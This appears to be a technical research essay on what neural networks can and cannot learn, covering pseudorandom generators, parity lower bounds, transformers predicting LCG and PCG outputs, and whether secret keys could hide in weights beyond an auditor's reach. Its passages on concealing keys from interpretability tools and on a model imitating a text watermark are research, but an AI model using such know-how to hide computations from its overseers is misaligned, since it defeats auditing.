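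Suppose the 128-bit seeds all give different 1,024-bit outputs. The generator's output distribution D then gives each of these outputs a probability of 2^-128, while the uniform distribution U gives every 1,024-bit string a probability of 2^-1024. The ratio is 2^896 for every output, so KL(D‖U) is 896 bits. A perfect model would have a loss of 128 bits per string, while a model that gives each bit a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1,024 bits.

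Fortnow's theorem shows that an efficient model can't close this gap. It applies to computable models whose max-entropy, the largest value of log2(1/μ(x)) over all strings x of length n, is at most polynomial in n. Networks normally meet this condition because the softmax function that produces their probabilities never returns zero. For instance, if a model always gives each value of the next bit a probability of at least 1/1000, its max-entropy on 1,024-bit strings is at most 10,205 bits.

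According to the theorem, if such a model fits a secure generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, meaning smaller than one over any polynomial in n. In the example, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let L(x) = log2(1/μ(x)) be the model's code length for the string x, and let f(x) = L(x) − 1,024 be its excess over the uniform code.
2. Averaged over the generator's outputs, f equals KL(D‖μ) − KL(D‖U), which is at most zero by assumption.
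3. Averaged over truly random strings, f equals KL(U‖μ), which is never negative.
4. L(x) is easy to compute and lies between 0 and 10,205, so a distinguisher can accept x with probability L(x)/10,205. Its advantage is the difference between the two averages divided by 10,205. The generator is secure, so this must be negligible.
5. KL(U‖μ) therefore lies between zero and a negligible number.

If no efficient test has an advantage above 2^-40, the two averages differ by at most about 10^-8 bits. By a standard inequality, the statistical distance between the model and the uniform distribution is then below 0.0001. The model's loss on the generator's outputs is at least 1,024 − 10^-8 bits, so it captures essentially none of the 896 bits.

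The bound on max-entropy is a technical condition that keeps KL(U‖μ) finite. The divergence would be infinite for a model that is uniform except for one string with probability zero. Fortnow shows that even without the bound, the model must be statistically close to uniform. The proof mixes a tiny share of the uniform distribution into the model and then applies the same argument.

### What such data leave in the weights

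The best efficient model is closer to true randomness than the generator it trained on. An auditor with unlimited time could recognise the generator's outputs by trying every seed, but would find almost no pattern in the model's probabilities. The black-box barrier concerns structure in a network's behaviour that efficient tools miss, and this model's behaviour has almost no such structure.

A network could in principle carry an unused copy of the generator among its weights, since Fortnow's theorem restricts only the network's probabilities, but the copy would not reduce the network's loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the efficient program that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. For the output of a secure generator, this program does little more than treat all strings as equally likely, and its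 length is nearly constant however long the output is.

The proof is a simple counting argument. A model can encode at most one string in 2^20 using at least 20 fewer bits than the uniform code. If it did so noticeably more often on the generator's outputs, checking for these shorter encodings would be an efficient test that broke the generator.

A model can still learn visible structure in the data. *Paper Review*, a commentary on Fortnow's article, proves more generally that if some computable distribution is indistinguishable from the data, the best computable model ends up close to that distribution. So if every string began with the same 24-bit header and continued with 1,000 bits from a generator, the model would learn the header and treat the rest as noise.

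In experiments with truly random data, training moved a real model's predictions closer to uniform. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model, on random sequences that would each take 704 bits to encode under a uniform code. The original Qwen2.5-0.5B model needed 1,068 bits on average because its earlier training had made its predictions non-uniform. Training on the largest dataset reduced this to about 840 bits for sequences the adapter had never seen, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, but no training sequence fell below 704 bits.

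### One key for all the examples

Fortnow's theorem assumes a fresh random seed for every string. If all the examples instead come from a PRF with one unknown key, there is an efficient model whose divergence from the data is zero. Finzi and colleagues describe such a model, which stores the key, treats the inputs as uniform, and puts all its probability on the correct output. Encoding a million one-bit outputs as noise takes a million bits, while the keyed model needs only 128 bits for the key and a fixed-length program for the function.

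So the best model in this case contains the secret, which is safe only because no efficient training method can find that model, as the learner-to-distinguisher argument shows. Fortnow makes a similar point about ciphers such as AES. A model with the key in its weights could compute the distribution of ciphertext-message pairs, but a training method that always found the best model would break the cipher.

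Training can also fail to find a good model when there is no secret. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule, in which each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 30, whose output looks random, the training loss did not improve. But simulating the 48 steps takes only 3,072 cell updates, so a short, fast program predicts the result perfectly. Neither theorem explains this failure, which must come from the networks and the way they were trained. In another experiment, with only 8 steps, a model learned to run rule 30 forwards as well as possible, but not backwards.

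### Memorised outputs and supplied keys

Fortnow's theorem describes the best models for the generator's whole distribution, but real training uses a finite sample, which a network may memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained transformers on uniformly random sequences and found that they could store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

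At 3.5 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters could store about 3,400 of the generator's 1,024-bit outputs. If it assigned them half its total probability and spread the rest evenly over all other strings, its log loss on each of those other strings would be about one bit higher than the uniform model's. It would then fit the full distribution slightly worse than the uniform model, so the theorem would not apply to it. Its weights would contain a list of past outputs, which would not help it predict new ones.

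The theorem also doesn't cover models that produce samples without calculating their probabilities. Such a model could reproduce the generator's distribution exactly by drawing a random seed and running the generator. A language model that reasons privately before answering may be able to do the same, because the probability of its answer is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning. But this doesn't make secrets learnable in general. Xiao proved in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* that if learning to predict labels is hard on inputs that an efficient algorithm can sample, then learning to generate samples is hard too.

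These results apply only to keys that the network has to infer. A developer could instead write a key into the weights, the training text could contain it, or worked examples could reveal it by including a PRF's intermediate values. If a task rewarded any behaviour that an opponent could not predict, the network could use a key of its own, which its random initial weights might supply. The proofs also do not cover weak generators, whose outputs fail some efficient test, and networks do learn some of these.

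## What gradient descent cannot learn, and the exceptions

Parity functions are not pseudorandom, and an efficient algorithm can learn one from a few examples. Gradient descent usually can't, even though a small network can compute any parity. Proving this requires no unproven assumption, whereas the argument about pseudorandom functions (PRFs) requires one but covers every efficient learner. The parity failure is specific to gradient descent, and certain changes to the training method remove it.

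### Solving parity by linear algebra

Suppose a function has four input bits and returns the parity of a hidden subset of them. Let s1 be 1 if the first bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and define s2, s3 and s4 in the same way. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

| Input | Output | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s1 + s2 = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s2 + s3 = 1 |
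| 1110 | 0 | s1 + s2 + s3 = 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | s1 + s3 + s4 = 1 |

Adding the first and third equations gives s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, the first gives s1 = 1, and the fourth gives s4 = 1. The subset consists of the first, third and fourth bits.

The same method works for 200 bits. With 220 random examples, the chance that the equations leave the subset undetermined is less than one in a million, and solving them takes about nine million bit operations. If a fixed share of the labels are wrong at random, elimination fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites a subexponential-time algorithm for this noisy version.

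### Why the gradient hardly depends on the subset

Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. To see what this reveals about a parity, write bits and labels as +1 or −1, so that the label y is the product of the input bits in the hidden subset. Let f(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which that output changes with one particular weight. For the squared loss (f − y)²/2, the derivative with respect to that weight is

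average of f·g − average of y·g.

Only the second average depends on the subset. It is the correlation between g and the hidden parity, which is g's Fourier weight on that subset. The squares of these weights over all 2^n subsets add up to the average of g². If g always lies between −1 and 1, that total is at most 1, so the average squared weight is at most 2^-n. For 200 bits, a typical weight is no larger than 2^-100.

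The signal is this small because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that computes the parity of 199 of the right 200 bits is correct 50 percent of the time, so its loss is no lower than that of a network that computes the parity of three wrong bits.

In practice, a training program estimates the gradient from examples. An average over N random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so reducing the error to 2^-100 takes about 2^200 (1.6 × 10^60) examples, compared with the 220 needed for linear algebra.

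Changing the architecture makes little difference. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, quote a general bound that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors proved in 2017. If the target is drawn at random from a class of H mutually uncorrelated functions, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most F²/H, where F² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The architecture affects this bound only through F, and for any network with polynomially bounded gradients, F²/H is negligible when H is 2^200.

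### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns devised a model of learning that captures this weakness. A statistical query learner submits a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of that function's average over the data. It never sees individual examples. After a series of queries, it outputs a predictor. The learner is efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, each quick to compute, and τ is no smaller than one over a polynomial. Gradient descent on the whole data distribution fits this model when its arithmetic has limited precision, because every derivative it uses is an average over the data.

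Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query learner can learn parities. A counting argument shows why. The average of any query is the sum of a part that ignores the label and a Fourier weight on the hidden subset. If that weight is smaller than the tolerance τ, an answer that omits it is still valid, and the learner finds out only that the hidden subset is not one with a large weight. The squared weights add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² subsets can have a weight above τ. With 200 bits and a tolerance of 2^-20, about one in a million, each query eliminates fewer than 2^40 of the 2^200 subsets, so the learner may need about 2^160 queries.

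### Cross-predictability and the failure theorem

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, extended this reasoning beyond parities and to random noise. They measured how much the possible targets resemble one another. Draw two functions F and F′ independently from the distribution of targets, and let X be a random input. The cross-predictability is

CP = the average over F and F′ of (the average over X of F(X)·F′(X))².

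If the target is always the same function, CP is 1. For random parities of n bits, the inner average is 1 when the two subsets coincide and 0 otherwise, so CP is 2^-n. This is as low as the CP of completely random functions, even though parities have a simple structure.

The theorem applies to gradient descent that uses m fresh examples at each step and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. Whatever the network and its starting weights, the trained network's accuracy is at most

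1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

J, which Abbe and Sandon call the junk flow, is the sum over all training steps of the learning rate times the length of the average gradient when coin flips replace the labels. J is polynomial if the network size, number of steps, learning rate and gradients are all polynomially bounded. If σ is also at least one over a polynomial, and both m and 1/CP grow faster than every polynomial, the accuracy tends to that of guessing.

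The proof compares the real training run with one on coin-flip labels. At each step, the expected updates in the two runs differ very little, and the added noise hides the difference. The final networks therefore have almost the same distribution, and a network trained on coin flips can't predict the target.

Abbe and Sandon proved a stronger version for parities and full gradients. For large enough n, gradient descent fails to reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(-n/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the noise has variance at least 2^(-n/10), and neither the learning rate nor the range of the derivatives exceeds 2^(n/10). At n = 1,000, 2^(n/10) is about 10^30, so the noise variance can be as small as about 10^(-30). Noise that small in the labels would not affect linear algebra, because it could be rounded away, but it stops gradient descent because the useful part of the gradient is even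 smaller.

### Training on one example at a time

The bound gives no information when m = 1, since the factor (1/m + CP)^(1/4) is then at least 1. There is a good reason for this. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and Abbe and Sandon proved that with a batch of one it can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, if it starts from a suitable network.

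The network in the proof is designed to run a chosen algorithm, as a computer would. Some of its weights serve as memory, and an update on a single example can write that example into them. Other parts carry out the algorithm's steps, such as solving linear equations. The network has polynomial size, and its designer can choose the starting weights without knowing the hidden subset. The construction still works with a small amount of noise in the updates.

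Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out how far this extends to larger batches. Let b be the batch size, and suppose the program rounds each derivative, which lies between −1 and 1, to a multiple of ρ. Two thresholds describe what SGD can do with a polynomial-size network of the designer's choice:

- If b × ρ is less than 1/8, SGD can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples.
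- If b × ρ² is greater than a constant times log n, SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner, so it can't learn parities.

Their results leave the range between these thresholds open. Thirteen bits of precision meet the first condition for a batch of 1,000 examples, and 23 bits meet it for a batch of a million. At 8 bits of precision, the second condition applies to batches larger than about 65,000 times a logarithmic factor.

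The first threshold follows from how much one example can change an average. In a batch of 1,000, a single example changes the share with some property by 1/1,000. If the arithmetic is finer than that, the learner can recover the exact count. It can count the examples that start with a given string of bits and lengthen the string until only one matches. The remaining averages then give that example's other bits. Although the learner uses a fresh batch for each round, it ends up with a genuine random example, and with enough of these it can solve the linear equations.

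Theorems by Abbe, Sandon and their co-authors show that some networks trained by SGD can learn a random parity in polynomial time. This contradicts an informal version of the parity result, which says that no such network can, whatever its architecture, batch size or starting weights. The usual argument for that version is that SGD works only with noisy averages. The argument holds for large batches at low precision, but a batch of one isn't an average, and even a large batch reveals individual examples if the arithmetic is precise enough.

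A narrower claim about ordinary networks may well be true. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD fails to learn parities if it updates only a few weights per step, or if the network's derivatives stay bounded and enough noise is added to its starting weights and updates. Nobody has a comparable proof for plain SGD on a standard network. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi note in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) that no technique exists for proving such lower bounds, although they do not expect plain SGD to outperform noisy gradient descent on regular networks.

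Reusing a fixed dataset weakens the guarantee too. On N examples, two different parities have a chance correlation of about 1/√N, so the gradient carries more information about the subset of bits that defines the target parity than a gradient averaged over all inputs would. With polynomially many examples, Kim and Suzuki could rule out success only within a particular polynomial number of steps, and only for gradients with worst-case errors.

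### When the subset is no secret

An ordinary network can fail to learn a parity even when there is no hidden subset of inputs to find. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018), a network with three hidden layers of 128 units was trained to tell whether a 13 × 13 grid contained an odd or even number of black squares. It learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The target was the parity of all 169 squares, so a statistical query learner could have output the correct function without making any queries.

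Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, found that whether gradient descent can learn the parity of all n bits depends on the starting weights. If every first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1, a wide enough two-layer ReLU network can learn it perfectly in one step of full gradient descent. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution instead, noisy gradient descent on a polynomial-size network with the same loss does no better than guessing, even after polynomially many steps.

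The ±1 weights work because they make each neuron's weighted sum determine the parity of the input. If a neuron's weights differ from the n input bits in D places, its weighted sum is n − 2D. Whether D is odd or even determines the input's parity, up to a sign that depends only on the weights. The output layer only has to learn to compute the parity from these sums. With Gaussian weights, the sums no longer follow this pattern.

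### Sparse parities and easier examples

A parity of a few bits is much easier to learn because there are fewer candidates. With 100 input bits, there are 161,700 subsets of size three but about 10^29 of size 50. If the subset size k stays fixed as the number of input bits n grows, ordinary two-layer networks can learn the parity from about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 100, that is about 10,000 examples for a parity of three bits and 10^18 for a parity of ten. When both k and n − k grow with n, training with large batches and limited precision fails.

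Accuracy may not improve until late in training. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on work by Boaz Barak and co-authors, who showed that gradient descent on a sparse parity gradually amplifies the relevant input bits during a long plateau in accuracy. A tool that reads the weights could in principle detect this progress before any test of the outputs.

Training on easier inputs first can shorten the time a network needs to learn a parity. Suppose the label is the parity of six bits whose positions are unknown, with each bit written as ±1. If all inputs are equally likely, no single bit is correlated with the label. If only 5 percent of the bits are −1, each of the six has a covariance of about 0.11 with the label, while every other bit has a covariance of zero. The network can use these differences to identify the six bits and then learn to predict the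 parity on uniformly random inputs.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved that such a curriculum helps even when the training data is the same with or without it. They mixed these sparse inputs into uniformly random ones, at a share of less than one in n^4. A two-layer network that saw the sparse inputs first learned the parity in about n steps. Noisy SGD on the shuffled data needed at least about n² steps, for any network of similar size. Setting up this curriculum doesn't require knowing the subset, because the inputs can be sorted by counting their −1s.

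### Supervised intermediate steps

Labels for intermediate results help even more. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of k bits into a tree in which each step takes the parity of two earlier values. They proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole computation in one gradient step if it receives the correct intermediate values during training.

The experiments used 64-bit inputs, a hidden subset of up to 32 bits, and 100,000 examples. With 32 hidden bits, a model trained only on the final answer learned nothing. A model trained on the correct intermediate values solved the task, as did one that generated those values itself and could check them for consistency. Without such checks, the model got better at the intermediate steps but never predicted the final answer better than chance, because early mistakes caused errors in the later steps.

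These results don't contradict the failure theorem, because the intermediate labels reveal the subset. Whoever writes the labels has to know which bits matter. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the same effect in a chain of parities, where revealing the earlier steps reduces a parity of three unknown bits to a parity of two.

A model trained to write out intermediate steps can later learn to omit them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves this for a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. The model first learns to write the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. Training then removes these steps from the left, phase by phase, until the model outputs the final parity directly, which is hard to learn from the final labels alone. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) leaves the intermediate steps unlabelled.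 It trains a model on the parity of one more bit in each phase and lets it carry forward an internal token from the phase before. In experiments, this did much better than the same sequence of targets without the tokens, though the analysis assumes that each token exactly matches the previous parity.

The theorems also concern only what training puts into the weights. A language model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks could solve for a hidden subset by writing out the steps of Gaussian elimination, without any weight updates.

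### Leap complexity

In the successful cases, the network can make progress in small steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a measure of how small the steps can be. Consider two functions of four relevant bits out of n, written in ±1 notation:

A = z1 + z1·z2 + z1·z2·z3 + z1·z2·z3·z4

B = z1·z2·z3·z4

Each term is a parity. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. In A, each term adds one new bit, so the leap is 1. B adds all four bits at once, so its leap is 4.

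Both functions depend on the same four bits, but a network learns A much faster than B. In A, the first term makes z1 visible in the gradient. Once the network has learned z1, the second term makes z2 easier to find, and so on. In B, the network has to find all four bits together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjecture that ordinary networks need about n^(L−1) steps of SGD to learn a function of leap L on n inputs, or about n steps if the leap is 1. With 100 inputs, that would be about 100 steps for A and a million for B, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

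They tested the idea with a network of 300 neurons and 100 input bits. The target was the sum of four parities, on the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned the terms in order, and the loss fell in stages separated by long plateaus. The largest leap was five bits. The conjectured time for learning the 14-bit parity alone is about 100^13 steps, or 10^26.

The conjecture covers only functions of a fixed number of relevant bits, with independent inputs, and it allows for rare exceptions among the coefficients. The proven part is limited to two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs, a particular class of functions and a modified form of SGD that trains one layer at a time. In related work on transformers, *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies functions built by composing k simpler ones, and compares its curriculum to a staircase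 that guides gradient-based learning.

### The loss surface around pseudorandom weights

The loss surface gives the loss for every setting of the weights, and training moves downhill on it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has conjectured that the surface becomes extremely irregular around weights that compute a pseudorandom function (PRF). Any gradient method would then get stuck in local minima or wander for an exponentially long time. Nobody has proved this, but training would fail even if the conjecture is false, because no efficient method can learn a secure PRF from examples.

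There is some reason to expect flatness instead, at least far from the solution. If we fix the weights of any polynomial-size network before drawing the key, the network's correlation with the keyed function is negligible for nearly every key, because a noticeable correlation would distinguish the function from a random one. The loss at those weights is therefore almost exactly what it would be with random labels. The surface may still be rugged there, but the key has almost no effect on it. This argument doesn't apply close to the solution, where the weights contain the key.

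A result on a simpler kind of model also suggests that flatness is the obstacle. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs up a tree, with each node applying a trainable map that is linear in each of its inputs separately. These models can compute parities, so gradient descent can't learn everything they can compute. Yet Furman and colleagues proved that the models have no bad local minima among weights of minimum norm, meaning the smallest weights that give the same function. From any other weights that aren't optimal, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss rising along the way.

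The difficulty in these models can come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues found a saddle where moving a small distance r can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 256 bits and r = 0.1, this bound is a constant times 10^-129. The loss is too flat near the saddle for gradient descent to find the way down quickly.

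This result shows that a hard learning problem need not have an irregular loss surface, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. The proof assumes that the model can represent the target exactly, and the hard example is a parity, which is not pseudorandom. Some ordinary nonlinear networks do have bad local minima.

### Mechanisms built from useful pieces

If training can only assemble a mechanism from pieces that each lower the loss, interpretability becomes easier. Disabling a piece should make the network measurably worse, so a researcher can find the pieces one at a time. Copies of the network saved during training should show the order in which the pieces appeared. Interpretability tools also wouldn't have to handle every function a network can compute, since training would rarely produce a computation like a dense parity, where no piece lowers the loss until all of them are in place.

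Real data often provide such pieces. Abbe and Sandon give the example of an image classifier. The objects in a picture are correlated with whether the scene is outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network probably already has some correlation with that pixel's colour, and gradient descent can build on it.

This picture has not been proved for large models. The results on leap complexity concern small networks, independent inputs and targets with few relevant bits, whereas text has strong dependencies and may require many interacting features. The universality theorems rule out a proof for all architectures, because a specially built network can learn a parity without first learning any useful part of it. Such networks look nothing like those in use, but researchers have not proved that plain SGD on a standard network must learn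 in small steps.

A piece of the computation may not stay visible, even if it was useful when it appeared. In *Learning through Internalization*, written steps make the parity learnable, but by the end of training the model gives only the answer. Researchers could follow how the computation developed if they had checkpoints saved during training, but would have to reconstruct it if they had only the final weights. The computation may also have no short explanation, even if every piece was useful, because thousands of small improvements can add up to a mechanism that nobody can summarise.

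## Pseudorandom computations that training does produce

Transformers can learn to predict some of the random number generators that ordinary software uses. These generators pass many statistical tests, but they aren't pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense, because efficient attacks on them exist. Some regularities in their output are much easier to detect than others, so gradient descent can learn the easy ones first. Researchers have also studied how the trained networks make these predictions.

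### Linear congruential generators

A linear congruential generator (LCG) computes each number from the one before it:

x_(t+1) = (a·x_t + c) mod m.

With modulus m = 16, multiplier a = 5, increment c = 3 and a starting value of 1, the sequence is

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

after which it repeats. It visits every value once, but odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 repeat every four steps, and those after division by 8 repeat every eight. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence visits every value, the lowest k binary digits repeat every 2^k steps.

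Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. In the basic experiments, they kept the modulus fixed, trained on 100,000 sequences with many different multipliers and increments, and tested on combinations held out of training. A network therefore had to work out each generator's rule from the earlier numbers in the sequence, because it couldn't have stored the answers in its weights.

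A transformer with one layer and one attention head was enough for m = 2,048. Two-layer networks reached 100 percent accuracy for moduli up to 2^32. The number of earlier values they needed grew roughly as m^0.25, so it increased about 16-fold from m = 2^16 to m = 2^32.

Algebra needs far less data than the method the networks learned. If the modulus is a known power of two and the sequence visits every value, three consecutive numbers determine a and c. In the example, the first two differences are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. This gives a = 5, and the first step then gives c = 3.

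The task was harder when the test moduli were also missing from the training data, and networks needed at least three layers. With six layers, they reached 60 percent accuracy for moduli up to 2^16, and the context they needed grew as m to a power between 0.24 and 0.33.

### How the trained networks predict

Tao and colleagues worked out much of the method that the one-layer network uses for m = 2,048:

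1. The network represents each number by a vector, called its embedding, which encodes the number's binary digits. The direction in which the embeddings vary most separates odd numbers from even ones. The next two directions group numbers by their remainder after division by 4.
2. To predict the number at position t, the attention head gives most weight to the number 2^k steps earlier, where 2^k is the largest power of two that fits in the context. The two numbers have the same lowest k digits. In the example above, the ninth number is 9, or 1001 in binary, and the number eight steps earlier is 1, or 0001.
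3. Weaker attention to other positions supplies information about the higher digits. Each neuron in the feedforward layer then favours a regularly spaced set of possible answers, and these sets overlap at the correct one.

Experiments support this account. With only the strongest attention link left at each position, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones. The network's accuracy also rose in jumps at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on, where a longer step back becomes possible.

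In a four-layer network trained on many moduli, one attention head picked out the largest numbers so far, which gives an estimate of the modulus. The researchers gave the network a sequence with m = 2,048 but replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with m = 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024. For m = 2,352, which is 2^4 × 3 × 7^2, they disabled a head that grouped numbers by their remainder modulo 14. The network could no longer predict the base-7 digits at all, but it still predicted the base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance. How it computes the higher digits remains unclear.

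The networks first learned to copy sequences short enough to repeat within the context, and only much later learned to predict the longer ones.

### Permuted congruential generators

A permuted congruential generator (PCG) keeps the numbers from an LCG hidden and outputs a scrambled version of each. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, uses a PCG with a 128-bit state and 64-bit outputs by default. A 16-bit version splits the state into two halves, combines them by exclusive or, and rotates the result to the right by the number in the state's top three bits. For example, the state 10100110 00110101 gives 10010011 after the exclusive or. The state's top three bits, 101, stand for 5, so the result is rotated five places to give the output 10011100. The scrambling hides half of the state and removes the short cycles in the LCG's low digits.

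In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer transformers on PCGs with moduli m from 2^14 to 2^22. The largest network had 52 million parameters and was trained on a dataset of about 5.4 billion tokens. As before, the test generators had multipliers and increments absent from training. The networks reached 90 percent accuracy after about half the square root of m outputs, which is 128 outputs for m = 2^16 and 1,024 for m = 2^22. At the largest modulus, a random guess is right one time in 2,048.

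In another experiment, the networks received only the top bit of each number from an unscrambled LCG with m = 2^16. They predicted the 256th bit with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Training on the larger moduli relied on a curriculum. For m = 2^20, a network trained from scratch reached only 4 percent accuracy at the 640th output after 75,000 steps. Another network started from weights trained on m = 2^18, and at first one percent of its training sequences still came from that smaller modulus. It reached 97 percent in the same number of steps. A longer run without a curriculum might also have succeeded.

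By Tao and Barkeshli's formulas, a trained network takes less than 10^11 operations to process one sequence at m = 2^22, while trying every multiplier, increment and starting state takes about 10^17. But training the network takes about 10^19 operations, so it reduces the total computation only for someone who wants to predict at least a hundred or so generators.

### Extrapolating to NumPy's generator

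For a 128-bit state, half the square root of the modulus is 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18 outputs. At eight bytes each, these would fill about 74 million one-terabyte drives. The networks also used one token for every possible output, which would require a vocabulary of 2^64 tokens.

This extrapolation to 128 bits goes far beyond the experiments, which covered states of 14 to 22 bits. The result also depends on the standard of success. If a network only has to beat random guessing by a fixed factor, the required context grows roughly as m^(1/3). For a 128-bit state that is about 7 × 10^12, ignoring constant factors.

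Even a reliable extrapolation would apply only to this method of attack. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and co-authors that recovers the state of such a generator from 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires knowing the multiplier, which the transformers were not given, but NumPy's multiplier is public.

### How much of the PCG networks is readable

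Tao and Barkeshli found structure in these networks too. For 8-bit outputs, the main direction of variation in the embeddings tracks the number of zeros in the output, and the next tracks the number of runs of zeros. Outputs that are rotations of each other, such as 00001111 and 11000011, therefore end up close together, which suits a generator that rotates its outputs. The same grouping appears at larger moduli, which helps explain why starting from a network trained on a smaller modulus works so well.

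The activations are also partly readable. Attention in the first layer peaks at 64, 128 and 256 steps back, as expected from the repeating digits of the underlying LCG. In one network trained on several kinds of generator at once, without labels, the third-layer activations clearly differed between kinds by the 128th output. Disabling single attention heads in the later layers harmed predictions for some kinds much more than for others.

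But the first four directions in the embeddings accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation, and the fifth and sixth had no clear meaning. Tao and Barkeshli left a full explanation of the mechanism to future work.

These learned computations were at least partly readable, but the researchers knew which generators had produced the data, which an auditor might not. They therefore knew to look for binary digits, powers of two and rotations. The weights also contained no secret key, only a general method for inferring each generator's multiplier and increment from the context.

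### A published cipher taught step by step

Training can't recover the key of a secure pseudorandom function (PRF) from its inputs and outputs. A network's weights could still contain a strong pseudorandom computation if training supplied more information than these inputs and outputs, or if the weights didn't come from training.

One could teach a network a published cipher such as AES from worked examples. AES replaces each byte using a fixed table of 256 entries, mixes small groups of bytes, and combines the result with key bytes by exclusive or. It repeats these operations for ten rounds. The whole function is hard to learn from its inputs and outputs, but each operation depends on only a few bytes.

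Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that even a linear next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function from suitable worked examples. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that such examples are difficult to obtain in practice, especially at large scale. They are easy to obtain for a cipher, because any implementation can print its intermediate values. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies the difficulty that arises when the examples come from sources that solve the same problem by different steps. A developer can avoid this by generating all the examples with one program.

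If the key is part of the prompt, the network learns only the public algorithm and its weights contain no secret. If all the examples use one fixed key, the weights have to contain that key in some form, but anyone who can read the training examples or run the network one step at a time can recover the whole key. They take the exclusive or of each byte before and after the key is added. For example, if a byte is 01100011 before and 11001000 after, the key byte is 10101011.

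Later training could teach the network to skip the written steps, as researchers have done with parities. The key would then be harder to find, because the intermediate values would exist only in the activations, if anywhere. But no one has proved that the key would be hidden from someone who can read the weights, and a probe for those values might still find it.

### A memorised table

A network can also memorise a pseudorandom function's outputs one by one. It would need about 300,000 parameters to store the truth table of a 20-bit function at the 3.6 bits per parameter reported in *How much do language models memorize?*, or about 1.3 million at the 0.8 bits reported in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. In the first paper, doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

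Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion parameters can store the full table of a function with at most 31 input bits, and a trillion parameters can store one with at most 41.

Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, probably saw memorisation of this kind. They trained a transformer on small sets of outputs from the Mersenne Twister, a common but insecure generator, and reported nearly perfect accuracy on the training data, which doesn't show that the network had learned the algorithm. The network's generated sequences passed 11 of 15 standard tests of randomness. Li and Zeng attribute one of the failures to the network repeating patterns from its training data.

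Text watermarks are a more practical example. One scheme uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes those tokens more likely. Someone with the key can detect that they appear too often. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. The model was never given the key, but it learned to produce text that the watermark detector recognised.

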